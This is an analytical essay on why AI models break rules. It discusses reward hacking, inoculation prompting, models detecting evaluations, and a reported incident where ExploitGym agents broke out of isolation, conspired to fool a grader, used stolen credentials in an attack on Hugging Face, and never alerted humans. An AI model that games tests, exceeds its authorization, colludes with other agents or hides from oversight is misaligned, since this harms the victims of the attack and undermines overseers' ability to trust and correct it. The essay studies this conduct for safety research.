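Developers worry most about reward hacking, in which training rewards a model for raising its score without doing the work the score should measure, for instance by deleting a failing test. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a paper on how reward hacking during real training can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning misconduct beyond anything the training rewarded. Other researchers have proposed a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model to misbehave, hoping it will behave better afterwards without that instruction.

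Giving a model permission to cheat during training could make it more honest. Suppose two copies of a model each earn a point whenever they delete a failing test. The first has instructions that forbid tampering, and the second has instructions that allow it. Their rewards are identical, so if training taught a model only which actions earn reward, the two copies would behave the same way afterward. If the first copy goes on to deceive people in other tasks and the second does not, the first must have learned something broader, such as a readiness to break rules for gain. Similarly, a forager who eats honey that her camp expects her to share gets used to ignoring her campmates' wishes. In a camp where finders may eat what they find, she could eat just as much without getting used to ignoring them.

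This fits Matthew Barnett's suggestion that what people internalize depends partly on the moral terms in which they learn a behaviour. But a model that only follows the conventions of its situation would also respond to the description, so the comparison cannot show that either copy values honesty.

Permitting a model to cheat during training could hide misalignment instead of preventing it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can leave emergent misalignment in place but limit it to contexts that trigger it. A model that was allowed to cheat might have learned to be honest in general, or to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the ones from its training. Ordinary tests would not distinguish the two unless they happened to include such a prompt.

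### Being watched and being told so

A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could behave well only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in the study distinguished the two internally. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test more than 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

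This shows that the model represents the information, at least roughly, but not that it uses the information when deciding whether to follow a rule. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* distinguishes what models represent internally from what they express or do about it, and notes that existing reports often measure only one of the two.

Telling models about an observer changes how they write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents about whether AI is conscious. When the instructions said that people were monitoring and evaluating the debate, the variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by 24 to 25 percent between the first round and the last. It rose by 22 percent when the observer was an automated system, and by 18 percent when the audience was university researchers who were not monitoring the debate. The agents had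 no rule to break, so the experiment is more about style than honesty.

It is also hard to tell a model that nobody is watching without drawing its attention to whether somebody is. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that people who hear such an assurance doubt it, which can make them more candid or more guarded. The paper avoids the problem by never mentioning an observer, and argues that its model therefore has no idea of one. That may be too confident, because if models can partly distinguish tests from ordinary use, an artificial-looking task could suggest an observer even when the prompt does not mention one. For the same reason, a prominent notice that a session is unmonitored may look to the model like part of a test.

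### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents what two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material and warn that those agents were often unreliable.

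The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw in a program and said that any other approach would fail. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved that way, which ExploitGym's designers did not intend. Many agents worked out that their task was impossible and started looking for ways to cheat. They soon found an answer that would have passed, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

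Expecting an inspection therefore did not keep these agents honest. The earlier calculations of when cheating is worthwhile leave out interfering with the inspector. A forager who fears a neighbour will smell honey on her breath could eat less honey or bribe the neighbour. If an AI agent thinks it can tamper with its grader, stricter grading gives it more reason to try.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one of them wrote. METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. Some had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. Another agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Odouard and colleagues' internalizers similarly lose their commitment when most of the group defects. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at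 least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some took their concerns to the other agents instead. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare, weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

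There were exceptions. One agent judged another's activity malicious and stayed out of it. A second went on using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines because it saw "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase. A third asked the other agents whether it should email a researcher for access to some data. One of them vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a person, and the third agent obeyed. METR thinks the agent that objected probably also took part in the attack. If so, it followed a norm against manipulating people while violating one against breaking into their computers.

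### Loyal to one another

The same agents were surprisingly loyal to each other. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any of them free riding. Some handed over their notes as their own runs were ending, when a good reputation could no longer help them. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs. One volunteer tried to put off its experiment for two hours, and another agent urged it to keep its promise. The volunteer considered whether backing out would be fair and decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

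In a person, that would look like conscience, but there are less flattering explanations. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. Many of the volunteers also thought they had already ruined their chances of a passing score, so they had little to lose. The agents also had some reputation at stake. They used consistent names, thanked and rebuked each other, and eventually began signing messages to prevent impersonation.

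For a few days, these agents had something like camp life, with neighbours who noticed and remembered what they did. That scrutiny bound them to a group that was trying to cheat, as Boyd and Richerson's argument would suggest. Giving AI agents lasting reputations known only to other agents might make them more dependable partners without making them more honest towards the people they work for.

### Misunderstanding, indifference and rival goals

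An agent may break a rule because it misunderstood the task, because it never came to value the rule, or because it values something else more. Misunderstanding could explain some of the odd results in the games, such as models shunning a partner that has just cooperated. It explains little of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were wrong about the scorer but understood which computers they had permission to attack.

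It is harder to tell whether the agents were indifferent to the norm or had a rival goal. Their ethical doubts suggest that they had learned something about the norm, but a model trained on human writing could express such doubts without being moved by them. METR had an AI agent classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The figures suggest that most of the agents were pursuing a passing score, which a model might learn to value if training had rewarded scores regardless of how it got them. But METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and pursuing a passing score does not explain why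 some agents gave up their own chances for the group.

Repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the same environment could help separate these motives. Researchers could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and let half of each group report an impossible task without losing points. Agents that only wanted a good score should stop cheating when they could solve the task or safely report that it was impossible. Agents that cared more about their peers should keep helping them cheat even when their own tasks were going well. An agent that valued the limits of its assignment would stay within them in every version, even when its task was impossible, it could not report this, and all the others had joined the attack.
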